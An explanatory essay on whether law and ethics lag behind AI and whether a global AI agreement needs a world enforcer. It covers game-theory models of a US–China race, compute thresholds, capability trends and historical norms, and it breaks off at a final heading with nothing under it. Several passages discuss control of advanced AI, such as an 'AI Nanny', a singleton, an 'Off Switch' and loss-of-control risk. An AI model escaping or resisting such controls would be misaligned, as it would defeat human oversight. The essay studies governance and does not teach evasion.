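# Why law and ethics may lag behind AI, and whether a global AI agreement needs a government strong enough to enforce it

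## What does the argument claim, step by step?

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some of it is hard law, which courts or agencies can enforce, but much of it is soft law, made up of guidelines, standards and pledges that they cannot enforce. Most hard law is national or regional, while the technology crosses borders easily. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), and people use those systems almost everywhere. The two governments have begun to talk about this. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said that they had agreed to do some "joint guardrails" for AI. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's own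 record of the meeting adds little detail.

A familiar argument gives a reason to expect little from such talks. It starts from the slowness of law, arrives at the need for something like a world government, and ends in a paradox. Large parts of it are in print. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, wrote that only "a powerful global government" could make a worldwide ban on self-improving AI workable. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, finds national rules wanting because of regulatory arbitrage (developers move to wherever the rules are laxer), and treaties wanting because no global authority can enforce them. Put together, the steps are these:

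1. Lawmakers write laws, and communities form norms, with past systems in mind, so the rules are out of date when they arrive.
2. A country's rules bind only where that country has power, so research continues elsewhere.
3. Only worldwide rules could therefore stop it.
4. Worldwide rules need an enforcer stronger than any violator.
5. Such an enforcer would need advanced AI.

The result is the enforcement paradox: only a body that has advanced AI itself could enforce limits on advanced AI worldwide.

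### Which premises carry the weight

Premise 1 describes the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules meant to govern it. The premise is empirical, so readers can check it against the record. It matters less than its position suggests, because even if a legislature passed a timely law tomorrow, research would continue abroad and premises 2 to 5 would still stand. The premise mostly adds urgency, since governments that are slow to agree with their own parliaments will probably be slower to agree with each other.

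Premise 2 says that a state's police and courts mostly have no power beyond its border, and predicts that dangerous research will therefore continue elsewhere. The first part is a legal fact, but the prediction depends on who else has the chips, the money and the people. If one country controls something that every developer needs, its rules affect developers far beyond its territory. The argument would then fail at premise 2, at least until someone else learned to make what that country controls.

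Premise 3 is an inference from premise 2, and "worldwide" may be too strong. If only two countries can build frontier AI, an agreement between them would achieve most of what a global one would. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes the diplomacy in these terms. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also treat the contest as one between two states, because few places have the computing power and talent. They expect restraint to get harder as more states join, so premise 3 could become true later even if it is false today.

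Premise 4, the argument's central theoretical claim, is about how self-interested states behave when no authority is above them. It comes from Thomas Hobbes's view that covenants without force behind them are only words. If the premise is false, states could keep a self-enforcing agreement, meaning one that each party gains by keeping, given how the others would respond to a breach.

Premise 4 also requires only an enforcer "stronger than any violator", which need not be a world government or a "singleton", though people usually read the premise that way. A world government is a single authority that can make laws for all states and force them to comply. Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" is broader: a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which could be a state, an alliance or an AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal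 and institutional means to halt dangerous AI everywhere, and suggests that the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states might hold it. Turchin and colleagues, however, think a UN agency fast and powerful enough for this job would be the functional equivalent of a world government, only with a single purpose.

Premise 5 is a technical forecast, and whether it holds depends on what "advanced" means. Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of an "AI Nanny", Ben Goertzel's name for a powerful but limited AI that keeps order while people work out how to build something better safely. The lowest level is a surveillance network with little intelligence. The next three are a system that relies on stored knowledge, a police force of many narrow AIs, and a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. (The US government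 has used "superintelligence" for all AI since September 2026.) The paradox arises only if the enforcer must own the kind of system that the rule forbids. If the surveillance network is enough to enforce the rule, there is no paradox, though there is still an enormous political problem.

### What there is to control

A frontier model is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train one, a developer runs text, images and other data through it, and software repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's predictions. Later rounds of training reward good answers and completed tasks. Training requires specialised chips, which very few factories can make, and data centres that house tens of thousands of these chips and supply electricity and cooling.

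Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26. A hundred thousand such chips running at full speed would need under twelve days, but real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so weeks or months is more realistic. A law can use a figure like 10^26 as a compute threshold, above which a duty or a ban applies.

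An enforcer can look for all this hardware. Turchin and colleagues counted around 200 chip factories in the world in 2019, and put large data centres, supercomputers and similar sites in the thousands. The finished model is harder to police because it is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, and running a copy takes far less hardware than training did. Better training methods are harder still to police, since researchers can carry them in their heads. When people disagree about whether enforcement is easy or hopeless, it is usually because some are thinking of chips and others of files and ideas.

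### Statutes, treaties and who does what

A statute binds everyone in the territory, including people who disagree with it, and regulators, police and courts enforce it. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, but no international police force enforces it. Many treaties let a party leave after giving notice, and a treaty normally reaches a company only once a government has passed a domestic law to carry it out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects practical reasons why some researchers still prefer international agreements to domestic rules. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably take cooperation across borders. States competing without an agreement could also easily neglect safety.

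Any rule on AI involves three separate jobs. Rule-making settles what developers may do, for instance by banning training runs above 10^26 operations. Verification lets one party check that another is keeping the agreement, perhaps by sending inspectors to count chips. Enforcement punishes breaches or makes them impossible, through penalties, denial of supplies or force.

One body does not have to do all three. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear programs, while states impose the sanctions, as they did on Iran and North Korea. Premise 4 seems plausible partly because it is easy to confuse "somebody must enforce this" with "one authority must stand over everybody". One of the parties can also enforce an agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United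 States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal.

### The prisoner's dilemma

People usually support premise 4 with the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Here the players are two states, and each chooses between restraint and racing to build the most powerful AI, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each state, with the first state's payoff listed first.

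| | Second state restrains | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| **First state restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First state races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second state holds back, the first gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If the second state races, the first gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. The first state therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The second state faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the basic game: racing alone is best, followed by joint restraint, joint racing, and restraint alone.

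A signed promise does not change the payoffs in the table, but a penalty for racing would. Suppose a state lost 3 points for racing. Racing alone would then give it 2 points instead of 5, and racing when the other state also raced would give it −2 instead of 1, so restraint would be the better choice whatever the other state did. Any penalty above 2 points would have the same effect. Premise 4 requires an enforcer because someone must be able to impose the penalty on either state, including the stronger one.

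It is disputed whether the AI race has these payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race is dangerous even for its winner. This in effect swaps two of the numbers, giving 5 for joint restraint and 3 for racing alone. Each state then does best by matching its rival, racing if the rival races and holding back if the rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. States can still end up racing out of fear, but neither gains by breaking a deal that the other keeps.

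Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out where one game turns into the other. Let A be the payoff to the state that gets there first, B the payoff to the state that comes second, c the cost that both suffer if either one cuts corners to go faster, and x the chance, below one half, that a careful state beats a hasty one anyway. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

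(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25 (numbers chosen only for illustration), the left side is 2. Each state then races regardless of what the other does if the shared cost is below 2, but mutual restraint becomes stable if it is above 2.

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, there is little uncertainty about the technology, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins. By their formulas, a state whose rival pauses does better to pause too if it considers catastrophe more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, pausing is better only when that ratio is nearly 9 or higher.

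Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and governments' beliefs about them matter more than their true values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that the dilemma survives even if only one player has an unconditional reason to defect, as long as the other knows it. A government that fears losing control of AI would therefore still race against one that does not. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that if both governments have this fear, a treaty between them strictly needs no enforcement once each is sure that the other will comply, and that the hard part is making them sure. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that restraint depends on each side's confidence that the other is constrained too. Giving them that confidence requires verification, which is a much smaller demand than a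 world government.

### Three goals that people confuse

How much enforcement a rule needs also depends on its purpose, and "stopping AI" can mean several things. The most important factors are how many people the rule must cover and how many breaches can occur before it fails.

Slowing all AI research has the widest reach. Governments would have to cover universities, start-ups and hobbyists, or else restrict the supply of chips, which would also slow much of the economy. But this approach doesn't need every laboratory to comply. If nine in ten do, research as a whole will probably still slow down.

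The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. People often confuse it with the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Neither text called for an end to AI research. For now, a ban on superintelligence has to cover only the few developers with enough hardware, but almost any breach could defeat it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that anyone who built such a system, anywhere, would threaten everyone. It therefore calls for global enforcement and for limits on some research, which are meant to stay narrow. As training gets cheaper, more people can break the ban, so the limits are harder to keep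 narrow and enforcement starts to resemble ending AI research altogether.

Safety standards, such as a duty to test a model before release, usually need the least from other countries. The US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to share safety test results with the federal government, needed no foreign consent. A country can refuse to let an untested model into its market, and one careless company abroad does not make the standard useless at home. Premise 3 hardly applies to rules like these. But a standard meant to prevent a catastrophe that would spread across borders has to hold everywhere, and one serious breach can defeat it, as it would defeat a ban.

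## Why do laws fall behind AI?

Making a law about a new technology takes several steps. Someone has to recognise a harm, officials draft a rule, parties and interest groups bargain over it, and a legislature adopts it. Companies then usually get a phase-in period, and engineers may have to write technical standards before anybody can tell who is complying. Legislators followed much the same steps for cars and medicines, but AI differs mainly in how much it changes during the process.

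David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could still change it easily, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what should change. If legislators wait until the effects are clear, firms, habits and investment have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. AI is an extreme case of this second problem, because no law can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published it. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be mistakes.

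The law professor Gary Marchant gave the best-known account of the pacing problem in a 2011 book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He blamed statutes written as if technology would stand still, and legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower to update them. The record on AI gives some support both to Marchant's view, which implies that faster institutions would close much of the gap, and to Collingridge's, which implies that a faster legislature would often regulate the wrong thing.

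### Where the time goes

The United States took several years to recognise the harm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that most policymakers saw AI as something like a consumer app or a cryptocurrency, because they judged it by what it could already do. Attitudes changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the White House had until then spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security.

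Specialists misjudge the speed too. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted how long a software task the best AI model could complete by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Her median guess was 24 hours. By March a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But in November METR, the evaluation group where she works, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, so her first guess may have been closer than she thought in March. A legislator could hardly have known which of her two judgements to trust.

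Drafting is hard because a rule must specify what it covers and what it requires. Amodei describes Anthropic's attempt to do this in its own voluntary safety policy. He thinks that if a company fixes a rigid list of requirements for future models, items that hardly matter could easily take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The 95% is a rough figure, and Amodei runs a company that any such law would regulate. His account is still evidence for Collingridge's side, because the people writing the list knew the technology well and could change the list whenever they liked.

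Serious bargaining over a federal law began in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would have overridden state laws. The sponsors still turned the core of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject.

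The process stalled at adoption. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. This delay has little to do with how hard AI is to understand, and it supports Marchant's diagnosis.

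A law may do little at first, even after it passes. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework that would require testing before release. It concluded that the requirement would bind only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, had the staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. Implementation also matters in California. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) examines the state's frontier AI law a year after it passed and treats officials' choices in implementing it as still important, both for the rest of the country and abroad.

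### The EU AI Act

The European Union started early, and its AI Act has now been through every step on the list.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| 14 June 2023 | European Parliament adopts a position with duties for the models behind such systems | 26 |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on a text | 32 |
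| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Original date for most high-risk duties | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Postponed date for those duties | 79 |

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and placed duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they have no single use. Member states had begun discussing general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared, but they left the details for later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU then "scrambled" to adapt the Act to generative models. The final text gave general-purpose models their own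 chapter.

The EU's AI Act is usually the main example given for the claim that law cannot keep up with AI, and the dates partly support it. ChatGPT, which the Commission had not planned for, came out 19 months after the Act was proposed in April 2021, and duties for such models did not apply for another 32 months. The Act's high-risk duties are now due to apply in December 2027, 79 months after the proposal, but more than half of that time falls after politicians agreed on the Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to turn these duties into technical specifications by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The Commission proposed postponing the duties in November 2025, and the EU has since done so. High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028.

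Legislators wrote the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models last, but it took effect before most of what they had proposed first. The Act lets companies that provide these models rely on a code of practice, which experts drafted in under a year, until formal standards exist. The duties for high-risk systems had no such stopgap. The order in which the rules took effect therefore depended less on how new the technology was than on how much paperwork had to exist before a company could comply.

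### Eighteen months at the current pace

To say how far behind a law will be, one needs a measure of how fast AI is changing. METR's measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that it is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. After t months, then, the horizon has grown by a factor of

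2^(t / 3.6).

If Congress passed a law today that took effect in 18 months, AI systems' horizons would double five times before it applied, assuming the trend holds. They would grow from 27 hours to about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. Each additional year Congress took to pass the law would multiply that figure by ten.

The 18-month figure comes from the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, most of which would take effect after 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act is the strongest, and would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could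 release an advanced model, while the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues give no start dates for these two. The FRONTIER Act would presumably need the least preparation, since nobody would have to write standards for it. But both bills rely on independent organisations to check the models, and the Institute for Security and Technology warns that an industry of private assessors would have to be built from scratch.

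The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary order a company to halt in an emergency. This power would start almost immediately, because such an order needs no finished standard and very few staff. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so the executive branch was reviewing models before any statute required it. A voluntary arrangement can be even quicker. For example, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

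The doubling time behind the 32-fold estimate looks reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in either direction would put the increase over 18 months between about 23-fold and 47-fold. It is less certain that the pace will last. Cotra puts the average from 2019 to 2025 at a little under two doublings a year, which would bring roughly a sixfold increase over 18 months.

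Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that equal multiples of a time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a 32-fold rise from today's level would be a larger achievement than one from a few minutes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues by contrast that the benchmarks overstate what the models can do. Naam compares projections from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

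Naam's figures are probably the better guide for laws about jobs or productivity, because those laws concern messy office work. They are less reassuring about hacking, where an attack either works or fails and a model can check its own progress, much as it can on a benchmark. Even the sixfold figure is large. By the time the law took effect, a safety test that officials designed around tasks of about a day would be applied to systems that could work for a month.

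### A threshold that better technique overtook

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure New York's RAISE Act uses. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with Illinois's, and all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The 10^26 figure goes back to the US executive order of October 2023, when no publicly known model had reached it. Legislators evidently hoped it would separate the most capable systems from the rest for some years.

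On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. So within a year of the law's start, some of the world's best models fell below the threshold that was supposed to identify them. Developers had found ways to get more capability from each operation, a trend that also makes violations of an international limit harder to detect.

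The comparison works only if the state and the company count the same operations. California counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If Kaplan had meant only the original run, the models might still have crossed the line. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on Twitter that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The two counts therefore match on the parts that use most of the computing power, but they could still differ elsewhere. For example, developers often train a model on text that a larger model has produced, and California's definition does not mention the computing power used to produce that text. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a separate clause for models trained this way.

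The law still partly covers Anthropic. A reply to backslashN's post points out that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models, such as Mythos, to exceed 10^26. In California, any developer with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained even one model over that threshold must publish a safety framework. But the developer must publish a report before release only for models that exceed the threshold, so a very capable model below it can be exempt. A company that built only efficient models below the threshold would escape the law entirely, however capable they were.

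The EU set its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models at 10^25, a tenth of California's, so it probably covers many of the models that California's misses. The lower threshold delays the problem, but as computing power gets cheaper, it also covers more and more small developers whose models are nowhere near the frontier.

### When general law is enough

Some lawyers think it is a mistake to describe law as falling behind technology. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, objects that a new technology often needs no new law. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she separated four problems that people group together as "lag": a technology may allow new conduct that calls for a special rule, it may be unclear how an existing rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, or the facts that justified a rule may no longer hold.

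Her categories are useful for AI because they call for different remedies. The 10^26 threshold now covers too little, and a legislature can fix that by changing one definition. It is uncertain whether a chatbot counts as a "product" under liability law, but courts can settle that case by case. Only the first kind of problem, such as whether to allow anyone to build superintelligence, needs lawmakers to decide something entirely new. Premise 1 makes the law look further behind than it is because it treats all of these as one failure.

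The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that lawmakers should mostly leave new technology alone, because general rules on fraud, negligence, contract and crime already apply to AI and judges can extend them as cases arise. He argues that hasty statutes follow a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation that goes back to the printing press, and that they tend to protect the big firms they are meant to restrain. His recent example is a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply.

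Regulators are already using general law the way Dickinson describes. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The commission was relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices. Congress gave it that power in 1938, in terms general enough to apply to language models without anyone having to foresee them.

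General law is limited because it acts mainly after someone has suffered harm. A victim must show who caused the damage, and the defendant must be able to pay. That works tolerably well when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it would be of little use after a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer or left no functioning court. Even for smaller disasters, somebody has to define the standard of care. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the framework it reviewed relied on liability to enforce its other duties, but that the framework stated liability as a single principle and left the workable standard for later. Dickinson's case is strong for everyday harms but much weaker for the dangers that lead people to propose a global ban.

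Dickinson also agrees with premise 1 more than he seems to. He argues that agencies face so many procedural hurdles that they stop updating their rules and turn to informal guidance instead, which is the same slowdown Marchant describes. Dickinson concludes that there should be fewer rules about particular technologies, while Marchant's readers usually conclude that the agencies should be repaired. Both expect a detailed AI statute to become outdated.

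### Laws that adjust themselves

A legislature can also write a law so that parts of it can change without another vote. The European Commission may raise or lower the EU's 10^25 line by itself, unless Parliament or the member states object. California gave its Department of Technology a weaker role. From 2027, the department must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but any change still requires legislators to act. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes". According to Hashim and colleagues, the act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the inputs used to develop them.

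Another approach leaves the details to competing verifiers. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues for a market of independent verifiers who answer for real-world results, because he says rules "freezing" today's practice will fail. Verifiers could update their tests every month. But if AI companies choose and pay them, they may compete by being lenient, so the government would still need enough expertise to check their work.

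A law's duties could also begin when models reach a certain measured level, rather than on a set date. The measurements are poor. The 12-hour estimate that surprised Cotra had a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours, and ErnestScribbler finds that one plausible systematic error could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the present pace. A duty that starts four months early or late is still far more timely than one that starts after a fixed 18 months.

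The harder part is choosing a measure that companies cannot work around. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories commit to limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes the idea but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. A compute threshold does count reinforcement learning, but better techniques have made it less effective. A law would probably need several measures, and an agency with the authority to replace them as they stop working.

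That authority makes adaptive law contentious. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block a model's release, but only over four named risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and with safeguards against political favouritism. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, American judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to spell out any power an agency has to adjust the rules. Amodei's proposal would require testing above a compute threshold, and Kaplan's disclosure six months later shows why that threshold should be easy to change.

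Amodei judged in June 2026 that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. He had supported transparency laws in 2025 because they would reveal risks without fixing a guess about them in legislation, which is close to what Collingridge recommended. He now advises regulating the dangers that have already appeared and preparing to respond faster to the next ones. Much of that preparation is hiring, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories to test. It suggests that with so few, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

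## Do ethical norms fall behind as well?

According to Premise 1, ethical norms lag behind AI just as laws do, but people who say this can mean different things. They may mean that existing moral concepts do not fit the new systems, so nobody knows what the right rule would be; that communities take too long to agree on a rule; or that everyone has agreed on a rule and companies ignore it. Only the last is a reason to want an enforcer. If the concepts do not fit, an enforcer would not know what to enforce, and if agreement is slow, people can try to speed it up.

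### When the concepts do not fit

In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the philosopher James Moor argued that computers keep giving people choices for which they have no policy, or only a poor one. He called this a policy vacuum, and thought a conceptual vacuum often came with it. For example, a legislature that wants to protect computer programs first has to decide whether a program is an idea that nobody can own, a text that copyright covers or a process that someone could patent. It also has to decide when two programs count as the same one. Legislators who set a compute threshold must similarly decide which operations count as training.

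Moor expected these vacuums to multiply because computers can do anything that people can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps. As computers spread, they change the activities they are used for. In the US presidential election of 1984, television networks used computers to project the winner while people in over half the states were still voting. The question changed from how efficiently computers count votes to what a fair election is.

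But Moor thought some wrongs involving computers were familiar ones, such as stealing a computer. He also remarked that ethical disputes often turn out to be about facts, and much of the argument over superintelligence looks like this. Hardly anyone thinks a company may take a large gamble with everybody's life, but people disagree about whether building superintelligence would be such a gamble, and that is their main disagreement. AI does raise conceptual puzzles, such as whether an AI system could ever have rights, but governments could limit training runs without solving them.

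### How long agreement takes

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). Ogburn thought that technology and other material conditions usually change first, customs and institutions adjust later, and the delay causes many social problems. According to the profile *William Fielding Ogburn*, the theory also predicts that new lags will appear as old ones close, because technology keeps changing. Ogburn's main test case was industrial accidents. By about 1870 factory machines were injuring many American workers, but courts kept applying older rules that made it hard for workers to win damages. Most states passed compensation laws only after 1910, a delay of some forty years. This is better evidence about law than about what people thought was fair.

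In *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, Osborne objects that Ogburn assumed the parts of a culture normally fit together and that norms progress in a known direction. Osborne also finds bias in how Ogburn selected his evidence. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* suggests that the idea of cultural lag survived such criticism because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure something. The objection matters for AI because someone who wants to ban superintelligence and someone who wants to build it quickly could both complain that public attitudes are behind the times and mean opposite things.

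Scientists have also sometimes agreed on a norm before anyone was harmed. Biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked laboratories everywhere to put off the experiments that worried them most, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that increased with the estimated risk, and not to do the most dangerous experiments.

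As far as anyone knows, laboratories kept to the pause for those seven months, even though they faced no penalty for breaking it. The norm succeeded without enforcement, but laboratories gave up little by following it. A small community stopped a few experiments for a short time, and Genentech, the first company to make a business of the technique, did not yet exist. Enforcement also followed soon afterwards, in June 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that laboratories had to follow to keep their federal grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at UCLA, used recombinant DNA on two patients in Israel and Italy without the approval he needed. Although he had treated them abroad, his funding came from the US, and the NIH withdrew some of it.

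The norm against heritable human genome editing (changing an embryo's genes in ways its descendants would inherit) came early too. Researchers introduced CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing method, in 2012. By December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington had declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had done this anyway, editing the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of the plan and had not stopped it.

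Chinese ministry guidelines had forbidden such work since 2003, but they carried no serious penalties. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally, an offence in general criminal law. A specific ban took effect in 2021. The norm did not stop one determined person with a modest laboratory, but it probably made punishing him easier. Scientists almost everywhere condemned the experiment, and China prosecuted its own citizen without a world government forcing it to. But it did so only after three children had been born. A government can tolerate enforcing a ban on embryo editing that late, but a single breach could defeat a ban on superintelligence.

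### Agreement about words

Companies and governments wrote ethical principles for AI fairly quickly. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of guidelines, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and taking responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84.

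The review describes this as global convergence, but its sample was lopsided, with 20 documents from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, none from individual African or South American countries, and none from a Chinese issuer. The guidelines also differed on what their shared principles required. Some of those that favoured transparency recommended that developers disclose source code, while others recommended disclosing how they used data or what their systems could not do. Data protection offices and non-profit groups tended to ask for audits, and companies tended to suggest technical solutions. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), another comparison of guidelines, found privacy and fairness in 17 of them but certification of AI products in only four.

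*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) explained why such agreement might change little. The principles resembled those of medical ethics, but doctors also share the aim of promoting patients' health and have a duty to put patients' interests first. They have a long professional history, as well as licensing boards and ethics committees that turn general principles into decisions about particular cases. Courts and professional bodies can punish doctors who fall short. AI developers had little of this in 2019, and their employers' main duty was to shareholders.

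Mittelstadt also thought that words like "fairness" and "dignity" hid disagreements that would appear only when somebody had to build a system. Agreement on a principle does not justify any particular rule drawn from it, so people have to argue for each rule separately. If this is right, the guidelines left much of the norm still to be worked out, rather than settling a norm that companies then broke.

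Medicine acquired many of its institutions late and after terrible failures, so the comparison with AI is less discouraging than it first appears. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the US National Research Act of 1974 followed the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Mittelstadt allowed that AI ethics would count as a success if it led to regulation with clear duties towards the people AI affects. The EU's AI Act goes some way towards that.

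### Whether companies keep their pledges

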